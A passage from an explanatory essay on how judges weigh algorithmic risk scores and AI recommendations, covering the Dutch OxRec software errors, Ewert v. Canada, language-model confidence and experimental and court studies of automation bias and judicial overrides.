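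The original formula also included migrant background. To avoid discrimination, the probation service removed this factor by giving everyone 30.75% of the weight for being a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had a migrant background. That might be reasonable when estimating the average risk in a population, but each individual either has a migrant background or doesn't.

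These gaps give a judge good reasons to depart from a score, but she should not do so just because she dislikes the result. If she knows that a defendant has psychosis, for example, she has relevant information that OxRec left out.

### What counts as "high"

OxRec labels a person "high risk" at a 50% chance of any reoffending or a 30% chance of violent reoffending. It labels a chance of any reoffending under 30% "low". For Static-99R, a revised version of Static-99, the "high" category starts at a 19.6% chance of sexual reoffending. A "high" risk on Static-99R could therefore be a lower percentage than a "low" risk on OxRec. Dutch officers who use Static-99R see the label and the points, but no percentage.

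It makes sense to use a lower cut-off for more serious crimes, but statistics cannot determine how much lower. If a court detained everyone above a 50% cut-off, it would be treating a needless detention and an offense that detention would have prevented as equally bad. With a 19.6% cut-off, it would be treating the offense as about four times as bad, because at that risk level about four people would not reoffend for every one who would.

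Courts do not automatically detain people because of a label, so the tools' designers may not have intended any such comparison. But a judge who reads only "high risk" may adopt the designers' idea of how much risk is too much. If she sees the percentage, she can make that judgment herself, as the law expects.

### Tools tested on other people

A likelihood ratio describes how a tool performed on the people in the study, and may not hold for anyone else. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered five tools that a prison service used on Indigenous inmates without checking whether the tools worked for that group. The tools assessed psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, and their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The scores were one factor in decisions about the security level, temporary absences and parole of Jeffrey Ewert, an inmate who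 identifies as Métis.

The trial judge accepted expert evidence that the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people. The expert could not say whether the difference was tolerable or profound. An appeal court ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools were likely to produce false results.

The Supreme Court disagreed, by seven votes to two on this point. Canadian law required the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure its information about offenders was as accurate as possible. The service had known about the concerns since 2000, and it had tested other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous inmates, but it had done no research on these. Ewert therefore did not have to prove that the tools were inaccurate. If the service wanted to keep using them, it had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous people. The two dissenting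 judges thought the law required only accurate record-keeping.

Ewert lost his constitutional claims because he had not shown that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous inmates, or that their results were unrelated to the prison service's aims. The case was about a prison service's duties, so it does not prevent courts from admitting scores as evidence. But it is relevant to supplementary use, because the service was at fault even though the scores were only one factor in its decisions. The ruling also made the service responsible for validation research, which a prisoner could hardly do himself.

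The effect on weight could be large. Suppose the invented tool had a false-positive rate of 40% in an untested group, with the same sensitivity and base rate. Its likelihood ratio would fall to 1.5, and the risk after a flag would be about 27%, compared with 37.5% in the original group. Without a study of that group, the judge would not know which figure to use.

Such studies are feasible. The review by Fazel and colleagues includes Canadian research on a different tool, the LS/CMI, with separate results for 1,692 Aboriginal offenders.

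### When the installed software is wrong

OxRec shows that a published validation study may not describe the software that officials use. Researchers at the University of Oxford developed the tool using data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners. Before the Dutch probation service adopted it in 2018, the developers tested it on 9,072 prisoners and 6,329 people on probation, as they describe in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (2019). It overestimated the risk of violent reoffending in the Netherlands, so they lowered everyone's estimates. Its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. One possible reason is that some facts had different definitions in the two countries. For example, the Dutch test used a record of "drinking a lot" in place of a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder.

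OxRec's developers published its whole formula. A later article, *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment for People in the Criminal Justice System* (2022), described OxRec as the most transparently reported risk tool its authors knew of.

The Inspectorate then examined the program code. The formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners were swapped, which made the estimates too low for most prisoners and too high for people who had not been in prison. The weight for drug problems in predicting general reoffending was 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. Both errors dated from 2018. Probation officers could not easily notice them, because the software did not show how much each fact contributed to the result. A training podcast had also told the officers that their own judgment was about as reliable as tossing a coin.

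The Inspectorate ran more than 2.9 million possible combinations of facts through both the correct formula and the installed version. The coding errors and the two missing facts together produced the wrong risk category for about 21% of combinations for general reoffending, and about 6% for violent reoffending. Most of the wrong categories were too low. Some combinations are much more common than others, so the share of real defendants with a wrong category could be higher or lower.

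The probation service paused OxRec on February 12, 2026, according to the justice ministry's letter to parliament (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). Officers had been using it more than 43,500 times a year, and the Inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mentioned its estimates. Human judgment may have prevented some of the harm, but the ministry said nobody could reconstruct that judgment afterwards, so it was impossible to establish whether the errors had changed the officers' advice or any court's decision.

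A defense lawyer could in principle have used the public formula to catch the errors, but publishing a formula helps only if someone checks the software against it.

### Confident answers from language models

Suppose a judge asks a language model whether two witness statements conflict. The model answers yes, with 90% confidence, and gives three well-written reasons. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the judge would also need to know how often the model would give the same answer if the statements did not conflict.

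Only testing can show whether the "90%" means anything, as with Copilot's account of its own reliability in *Weber*. Even a well-reasoned recommendation may be unreliable, because a chatbot's answer can depend on how someone words the question, as it did in the case of the dog in the hot car.

Researchers could measure the likelihood ratio by writing 200 pairs of witness statements, 100 with a conflict and 100 without. If the model reported a conflict in 85 of the first group and 17 of the second, the ratio would be 5. They would need to use the same version of the model that the judge used, with similar instructions and documents of similar length. To test the model's stated confidence, they could check whether about 90% of the answers it gave with "90% confidence" were correct.

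Testing the model's accuracy would be much harder for a question such as whether a witness is lying, because researchers seldom know the truth in real cases. They could compare the model's answers with past verdicts, but that would measure agreement with the courts, including their mistakes. The model may also have learned the outcomes of published cases during training.

Asking the same model three times is no substitute for a test. If each answer had a ratio of 5 and the judge treated the answers as independent, she would multiply the ratios and get 125. But the answers come from the same model reading the same documents, so they are likely to share mistakes, and multiplying their ratios would be another form of double counting.

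If the model's reasons cite particular pages, the judge can read those pages and give any contradiction the weight it deserves. She should then give the model's conclusion little or no extra weight.

### Questions for the judge

A judge who wanted to give a recommendation its proper weight would need to answer these questions:

1. What exactly does the output predict or claim, and over what period?
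2. How often does the system produce this output when the claim is true, and how often when it is false?
3. Who tested it, and were the people or documents in the test similar to those in this case?
4. Is the installed version the one that the researchers tested, and did someone enter the facts correctly?
5. If the output is a probability, is it well calibrated for people like this defendant?
6. If it is a label, where is the cut-off, and who chose it?
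7. Which of the facts behind the output has she already taken into account?
8. What does she know that the system did not, and does it make the claim more or less likely?

A Rule 702 hearing could answer several of these questions, but judges usually receive risk scores at sentencing without one. Published research often provides no answer to the second question. Even a judge who reasons perfectly can therefore weigh the output properly only for some tools and in some cases.

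Incomplete answers can still be useful. If the false-positive rate of the invented tool could be anywhere from 25% to 50%, its likelihood ratio would be between 1.2 and 2.4. A flag would then raise a 20% risk to somewhere between 23% and 37.5%, before allowing for any overlap with the file. If the judge would release the defendant at either figure, the uncertainty does not affect her decision. But if she would release him at 23% and detain him at 37.5%, she should not let the flag decide the case.

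## Automation bias: what it is and how experiments measure it

The argument for admission also assumes that the judge's assessment of the evidence stays independent of the recommendation. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested something close to this assumption, mostly by showing people a few facts about a defendant along with a computer's assessment and measuring how it changes their answers.

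### Why someone might follow a recommendation

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), drawing on a 2010 article by Parasuraman and Manzey, describes automation bias as a tendency to treat automated suggestions as infallible and trust them instead of looking for other information. People with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation, which psychologists call an error of commission. A judge would make one if she detained a man labeled "high risk" without noticing that his file listed the same conviction twice. People may also miss a problem because the system did not flag it, which is an error of omission. A judge would make one if she missed a contradiction in a transcript because she stopped reading after a chatbot found none.

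Following a recommendation is not enough to show automation bias. Suppose a judge is inclined to release a defendant but detains him after seeing the label "high risk". She may have neglected the rest of the file, but other explanations are possible.

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or suggestion on a later judgment, whatever its source. An anchored judge may read every page carefully and still end up closer to the AI's score than she would have without it. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's advice as a facet of automation bias. In court, it is useful to distinguish anchoring from neglect of the file, because making a judge read the whole file would address the neglect but might not reduce the anchoring.

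She may also be right to follow the tool. If it predicts better than she does, she ought to move toward its estimate. Her reliance becomes a bias if she moves further than the tool's accuracy warrants, or follows it just as readily when the file shows it has made a mistake.

Finally, she may want to protect herself from blame. If she releases a man against the tool's advice and he hurts someone, the newspapers will blame her. If the tool had recommended his release, she can point to that recommendation. A judge in this position might read the file, independently conclude that the man is safe to release, and still detain him because the tool advised it.

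### Why agreement rates mislead

Agreement with a tool is easy to measure, but it does not prove reliance, as the discussion of *SCHUFA* explained, and it does not show whether the tool improves decisions. Suppose a judge who has not seen a tool's answers would agree with it in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Both are right in 60 of those 75 cases and wrong in 15. In the other 25, the tool is right in 15 and the judge in 10. Working alone, the judge therefore gets 70 cases right and the tool gets 75.

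Now the judge sees the tool's answers and switches in 10 of the 25 disagreements. Agreement rises to 85% whichever cases she picks, but her accuracy depends on which ones they are:

| What the judge does | Agreement with the tool | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees the tool's answers | 75% | 70 |
| Switches in 10 cases where the tool is right | 85% | 80 |
| Switches in 10 disagreements at random | 85% | 72 on average |
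| Switches in 10 cases where she was right | 85% | 60 |
| Copies the tool every time | 100% | 75 |

Suppose a judge initially disagrees with a tool in 25 of 100 cases and gives way in 10 of them. Her final decisions match the tool's recommendations 85% of the time, but most of those matches would have occurred anyway. The share of disagreements in which she gave way, 40%, is a better measure of her deference. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) builds this point into a mathematical model of judges. In the model, a judge's willingness to follow a tool affects only the cases she would otherwise have decided differently, so the agreement rate overstates that willingness.

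In the last row of the table, the judge copies the tool and becomes more accurate than she was alone, but she no longer assesses anything. The argument for admission assumes both that the tool makes her more accurate and that she still assesses the evidence, and this case shows that the first can be true when the second is false.

Prison officials in Catalonia reportedly depart from RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, in only 3.2% of cases, yet only 18% of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend (both figures cited in Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*). The officials' low rate of departure may well reflect automation bias. They might also have given many of the same ratings themselves, and changing a rating requires a second person's approval, which gives a busy official a good reason to leave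 it alone.

Court records cannot normally show what a judge would have decided without the tool, because she decides each case once. In an experiment, researchers can ask the same people for an answer before and after they see the advice, or show the advice to a randomly chosen group and compare that group's answers with everyone else's.

### Advice after a first answer

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) recruited 103 Americans online, about three-quarters of whom said they had served on a jury. Each participant read short descriptions of the sex, age, charge and criminal record of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Participants then saw a computer program's prediction, along with a statement that the program was right 68% of the time, and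 answered again.

Participants changed their answer in 390 of 5,150 cases (7.6%). Agreement with the program rose from 71.7% to 77.3%, while accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%. Since every answer was yes or no, these figures imply that about 230 of the changes corrected a mistake and about 160 created one. Participants showed no skill in choosing when to defer to the program. It was right in about 64% of the cases where they initially disagreed with it, so about 64% of their changes would have corrected a mistake if they had deferred at random, compared with the 59% or so that did. Copying the program every time would have made them right in 68% of cases.

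The 7.6% figure understates the program's influence, because in most cases participants already agreed with the program and had nothing to change. They initially disagreed 1,458 times, and the advice reduced that number by 290, or about 20%.

The choice of denominator also affects one of the study's main conclusions. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that lenient advice, which predicted no new crime, had a stronger effect than harsh advice, which predicted one, because people who received the lenient advice were more likely to switch to it. But participants had initially disagreed with the lenient advice much more often, 1,149 times compared with 309. As a share of those disagreements, the net gain was 18% for the lenient advice and 26% for the harsh advice, so by that measure people resisted the harsh advice less.

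In a follow-up, the researchers told new participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. Some saw mostly correct advice at first and others mostly wrong advice, but this had no detectable effect on how often they followed the advice. That is hard to reconcile with justified reliance, which should grow or shrink with experience. Each group had only 20 people, though, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

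### A score alongside the facts

American judges often receive a score with the rest of the file, before they have decided. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested an arrangement closer to this with 554 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker estimated how likely each of 25 defendants was to miss court or be arrested if released before trial. One group saw only a short profile of each defendant, while the other also saw a risk tool's estimate.

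The researchers measured influence by how far the tool moved people from the unaided answer toward its own:

influence = (aided estimate − unaided estimate) / (tool's estimate − unaided estimate)

If people without the tool estimate a defendant's risk at 30%, and people who see the tool's estimate of 50% put it at 42%, the second group's estimate is 12 of the 20 percentage points closer to the tool's, so the tool's influence is 0.6. Influence averaged 0.61 in the experiment, so participants gave the tool more weight than their own judgment.

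The experiments measured different things, which may explain why this result differs from the small effect that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found. Someone who raises an estimate from 20% to 40% has changed it a lot, but would still answer "no" to a yes-or-no question. People may also be reluctant to change an answer they have just given and can still see on the screen.

An influence of 0.61 may not be too high. The tool wrongly rated 10.1% of the defendants who caused no trouble as high risk, compared with 17.7% for unaided participants and 14.8% for participants who saw its estimates. Of the 156 people who explained how they had used the tool, the ten who said they followed it completely had the best average results. If accuracy is the only concern, most participants relied on the tool too little.

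Other results are harder to defend as sensible reliance. When the tool's estimate was higher than the unaided one, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When its estimate was lower, race made almost no difference. Participants were also more likely to go above the tool's estimate when a defendant had a long record, although the tool had already taken the record into account. This double counting, described in the previous section, happened with profiles only a few lines long.

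Participants could generally tell how strongly the tool had influenced them. This gives slight support to judges who say that a score made no difference, such as the trial judge in *Loomis*, though he, unlike the participants, had a decision to defend. Participants were much worse at judging how accurate the tool's predictions and their own were. Their opinion of the tool's accuracy was unrelated to how well it had done on the defendants they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse those predictions tended to be.

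*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by Green and Chen, reports a later experiment in which 1,156 people made the same kind of prediction. Even the group that learned the outcome after every case failed to match its reliance to the tool's accuracy. Judges get far less feedback, and when they detain someone, they never find out whether that person would have come back to court.

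### Wrong advice in easy cases

In the experiments described so far, the tool was often right, so following it was often sensible. Agudo and colleagues tested what happens when the tool is clearly wrong. They showed 150 Spanish participants three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed toward guilt or all toward innocence. A supposed AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third.

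Half the participants saw the AI's rating first, chose whether to confirm or change it, and then gave their own judgment. The other half gave their own judgment before seeing the rating. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the answer that the testimony supported, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first.

However, only 25 of the 150 people kept the AI's wrong rating when asked to confirm or change it. Another 58 gave the right one, so the remaining 67 must have chosen the only other option, a "medium" probability of guilt. Most of those the AI misled therefore chose a rating between the AI's and the one the witnesses' testimony supported. That looks more like anchoring or sincere doubt than blind trust.

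Some doubt was reasonable, because the AI had been right twice and nobody had told the participants how often it made mistakes. In a criminal trial, the effect of such a compromise would also depend on its direction. A medium probability of guilt is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a juror who moves from "high" to "medium" should acquit a defendant they would have convicted on the testimony alone, while one who moves from "low" to "medium" should still acquit.

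Judging the evidence before seeing the AI's rating did not protect people's final answers. Among participants who judged first, the share with the right answer fell from 66.2% to 43.2% after they saw the AI's incorrect rating, as some who had been right changed their answers. The group that saw the AI's rating first scored 34.2% at the same step, and the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

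A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, used nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people who had seen the AI's rating first put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not yet seen it. When the testimony pointed to guilt and the AI wrongly suggested innocence, the averages were 71 and 80. A shift of about ten points is real, but it seems much less alarming than the first experiment's fall from 66% to 37%. That experiment's three-option scale probably exaggerated the effect, because a small loss of confidence could push someone into the next category.

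Correct advice helped people in the first experiment but made no significant difference in the second, perhaps because the cases were so easy that people had little room to improve.

In Green and Chen's later experiment, people who made a prediction, saw the tool's estimate and then predicted again did better than those in any other group. This result is more favorable to judging first than that of Agudo and colleagues, but the two are compatible. Green and Chen measured average performance with a reasonably good tool, while Agudo and colleagues looked at cases where the AI was wrong. Judging first may improve decisions overall and still leave people exposed to the tool's worst mistakes.

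### Following the tool for cover

None of these participants would have to answer to reporters or voters if a defendant they released committed a crime. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky to find out whether judges follow recommendations to protect themselves. Kentucky courts have used an algorithm to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In June 2011, the state also began recommending that judges not require money for release when a defendant's score fell below a cut-off.

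The scores had existed for decades, so the recommendation added nothing to the algorithm's prediction about any particular defendant. If judges used the tool only to predict behavior, the change should have made no difference. If a recommendation also reduced the consequences judges faced for mistakes, they should have become more lenient toward the defendants it covered. Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off, before and after the change, and found that the recommendations increased lenient bail by about 50%. Judges were more likely to reject the lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same level of risk.

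This is good evidence that a recommendation does more than convey a prediction, but weaker evidence about the judges' motives. A recommendation also indicates how much risk the state considers acceptable, and some judges may have followed it because they thought that was their duty. Green and Chen note that Kentucky also made risk assessments mandatory in these decisions in 2011. Some judges may have started paying attention to the scores only then, so the predictions themselves could explain part of the change.

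One experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used payments to protect participants from losing money if they followed a program's wrong advice. In one version, participants earned 10 pence whenever they agreed with the program, even if it was wrong. If they disagreed with it, they earned 20 pence when they were right and lost 50 pence when they were wrong. They changed their answers about twice as often as people who received no such payments. In another version, participants gained 20 pence for a correct prediction and lost 20 pence for a wrong one, whatever the program had said, and this had no effect on how often they changed their answers.

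Small payments to 20 people per group are a crude substitute for the career incentives judges face. Still, the experiment shows that people can defer more to a tool without trusting it more. If judges do the same, warning them about a tool's flaws would not change their incentives. Deferring to avoid a penalty does not always reduce accuracy. Participants with the 50-pence penalty were right 64.5% of the time, compared with 61.6% for those without payments, because the program was better at the task than they were.

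### Time pressure and experience

Unlike online participants, judges are experienced professionals who often have little time for each case. Rosbach and colleagues studied both experience and time pressure in pathology. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of cells that were tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

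The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI's help (about 7%), a pathologist switched from a right answer to a wrong one that matched the AI's. In 29 others, the AI's advice led a pathologist to correct a wrong answer. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, but the pathologists' estimates were closer to the true percentages on average when they had its help.

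The AI may not have caused all 38 harmful changes. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day might say 23% two weeks later without any advice, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided.

Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common; there were 19 in each condition. But it increased the average error in those cases from about 19 to 28 percentage points, and participants generally moved further toward the AI's estimates. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. If judges behave similarly, AI recommendations would influence them more in a crowded bail court, and experience would offer some protection. However, pathologists examining cells have a more uniform task than judges, and they don't hear lawyers argue that the AI is wrong.

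### From online participants to judges

Most of the evidence on how risk scores affect judgments about defendants comes from studies of laypeople. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out that people recruited online are not representative of experts, and that they usually only make predictions, while experts make decisions. The recruits also work from a few lines of text. A judge has a file, two lawyers and the defendant in front of her, which could reduce the score's influence or make a simple number more tempting.

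The results may apply more directly to jurors, who are laypeople too. The experiments by Agudo and colleagues are the closest to a juror's task, because participants had to decide from testimony whether someone was guilty. Unlike the participants, however, jurors hear arguments about the evidence and deliberate with one another.

Legal training does not make people immune to anchoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several controlled experiments in which professional judges showed anchoring, though the anchors did not come from AI. They also cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors in setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge who relies on a risk score may therefore be using it in place of another person's suggestion rather than her own independent assessment.

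Much less experimental evidence exists on sitting judges who receive AI advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on decision aids in the legal field as "still in its infancy", and the laboratory studies of AI advice they discuss used laypeople. They see no sign so far that judges rely on the tools too much, and a study of sentencing in Virginia found that the recommendations' influence declined over time.

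The first randomized trial in a real court was a Wisconsin bail study, analyzed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). A judge received the score in some cases but not in others. Raji and Liu warn that this design can affect how a judge responds. A judge who sees scores in only half of her cases may ignore them all to treat defendants consistently, and might follow them more often if every file contained one.

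## What judges do with recommendations in real courts

Researchers have asked three questions about AI recommendations in real courts: whether they change judges' decisions, whether the changes are improvements, and whether judges override the recommendations in the right cases. The answer can be yes to one question and no to another, as the example in the previous section showed.

### One judge in Dane County

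The Wisconsin trial took place at bail hearings in Dane County, where the judge mainly chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which the person must pay to the court. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the trial and described it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

The judge received the defendant's Public Safety Assessment in even-numbered cases and decided without it in odd-numbered cases. The assessment included scores for the risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, a warning flag for violent crime, and a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

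Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They describe the results as an illustration of their method, because the data were interim and covered only about 40% of the cases in the trial. One judge made all the decisions. Their counts give the following picture:

| | Assessment hidden | Assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
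| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendations raised the judge's agreement with them by 5.6 percentage points, which is more than chance would easily explain. Without seeing them, the judge would have disagreed with about 30% of them, so the increase amounts to roughly a fifth of those disagreements. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found an effect of similar size among online participants.

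In this trial, the judge agreed with the recommendations 75.5% of the time when they were visible and 70% of the time when they were hidden. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report 70% as the rate for visible recommendations.

The judge used cash bail about equally often with and without the assessment, but for somewhat different people. Among defendants for whom the tool recommended cash bail, the share who got it rose from 43% in odd-numbered cases, where the judge did not have the assessment, to 52% in even-numbered cases, where the judge did. The judge clearly did not just copy the tool, since almost half of its recommendations for cash bail were still rejected.

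### Whether the score reduced mistakes

Measuring mistakes is harder than measuring agreement, because nobody finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same problem at a lending company, which knew whether its borrowers repaid but not whether rejected applicants would have.

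The random assignment in Dane County avoids this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number, *N*, would commit a crime if released on a signature bond. Without the score, the judge releases 750 people and 150 of them commit crimes. The other *N* − 150 potential offenders must be among the 250 who got cash bail, so 400 − *N* people got cash bail needlessly. With the score, the judge also releases 750, but only 140 commit crimes, so the number of needless cash bails is 390 − *N*.

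Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. In this invented example, the score led to ten fewer crimes by released people and ten fewer needless cash bails.

The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. The comparison would be misleading if, for example, the judge told a defendant that he had a high score and this frightened him into behaving well.

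In the real trial, the score made no significant difference to either kind of mistake. This was true for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and for each race and sex examined separately. With about 945 cases in each group, the trial could easily have missed a change of two or three percentage points, but it is reasonable evidence that the score neither greatly improved this judge's decisions nor made them much worse. The judge did change some decisions because of the score, so those changes may have included roughly as many mistakes as improvements.

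The judge was right not to follow every recommendation. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the researchers estimated that always following it would have led to substantially more needless cash bail. But they found no sign that seeing the score helped the judge choose which recommendations to reject. The best rule they found was to show the judge the score only when several of the tool's warnings were high, which would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

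The trial could also have understated the tool's influence. Raji and Liu point out that a judge who sees scores in half her cases may learn what tends to earn a favorable score and apply the same pattern to the other half. The two groups would then look similar even if the tool had changed her thinking in both. The trial also covered only one judge's 1,891 decisions, so it could not measure how much judges differ from one another. Later studies found that they differ a great deal.

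### Virginia's sentencing scores

In July 2002, courts across Virginia began scoring many people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies, aiming to keep the quarter with the lowest scores out of jail or prison, or at least to shorten their terms. If a defendant scored below the cutoff, the judge saw a ticked box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge could ignore this recommendation without giving reasons, because the usual sentence still complied with the state's guidelines.

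*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the tool's cutoff with otherwise similar defendants just above it. Those whom the tool recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, although they diverted only 44% of the people for whom the tool recommended it.

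Yet Stevenson and Doleac found no net change in how many eligible defendants went to jail or prison, or for how long. They compared eligible defendants before and after the tool's introduction, using defendants the tool did not cover to account for other changes in sentencing. Judges apparently treated an empty box as advice against leniency, so harsher sentences for high scorers roughly offset more lenient ones for low scorers. Reoffending didn't fall either. If anything, the share of defendants convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point.

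Judges often departed from the tool's scores for young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the nine points for having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and judges often spared defendants under 23 from incarceration despite their high scores. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed it, the increase would have been about 15 percentage points.

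These overrides probably made it harder for the tool to reduce crime. They were not necessarily mistakes, because a judge can believe that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend but also less to blame. In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether the overrides were wise depends on how much a court should care about blame, which the tool did not measure.

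The differences by race are much harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where it had the most influence. A judge's freedom to depart from a score can protect a defendant from a crude formula, but it also allows the judge's own prejudices to affect the decision.

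Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, by 50%, 100% or 300%. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. The tool gave no probability of reoffending, so judges could not easily have learned from it that these defendants were less likely to reoffend than they had thought.

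Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from political blame for leniency, and several judges gave the same explanation in interviews. This fits the evidence from Kentucky that recommendations can protect judges from blame.

Stevenson and Doleac take the gradual decline in use of the nonviolent scores as a sign that judges didn't find them useful. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research that found that Virginia judges varied widely in how well they understood risk assessment and whether they followed it.

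These results reflect the decisions of prosecutors as well as judges. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and the two sides had often agreed on a sentence before the judge saw the case. Prosecutors could use the risk score in those negotiations, so some of the judges' apparent deference to it, and some of their apparent resistance, may have come from prosecutors.

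### Who beats the algorithm

Bail decisions are a better test of whether judges override predictions wisely, because judges have fewer legitimate reasons to do so. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where the law lets bail judges consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

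Judges overrode 12% of the city algorithm's recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them. They still paid attention to the algorithm, since the share of defendants released fell by about 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detention.

A lenient judge will often override a strict algorithm, even if she agrees with it about who is most dangerous. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked whether the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have caused less trouble than the 80 she released.

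Some of those 80 would be people the judge had detained, so no one could observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers could use those judges' results to estimate how low-scoring defendants in general would behave.

On average, judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. But the remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, which shows that human discretion can improve decisions.

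The successful judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm, such as criminal records, in much the same way, and overrode it about equally often. Judges in this city usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings such as a threat to a victim. They were also more easily distracted by other cases. After hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer people in the following work periods, a pattern the stronger judges did not show. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that the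 drop reached about 12 percentage points.

In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. They were also more likely to order treatment or counseling instead of demanding money. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race.

A court would have difficulty using these findings to decide which judges to trust. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, although fewer of the stronger judges had worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges were also too uncertain to place each judge reliably in one group or the other.

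These results are compatible with those from Dane County, where following the tool would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone. The Dane County researchers tested the tool's actual recommendations, including its preference for cash bail, while Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did. A tool can rank defendants well by risk and still give bad advice because its cutoff is too strict.

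The study also doesn't show that the recommendations made decisions worse. It compares judges who saw the recommendations with the algorithm itself, not with how those judges would have done without them. A judge who overrode the algorithm badly in 18% of cases may still have made better decisions in the other cases because of its advice.

### Why frequent overrides prove little

A judge can override many recommendations without assessing anyone individually, for example by detaining everyone charged with a gun offense, whatever the score. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that judges think for themselves. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often reject recommendations to release people, which raises detention rates.

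A judge who overrides an algorithm may be following a pretrial officer's recommendation without independently assessing the evidence. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, these officers recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention.

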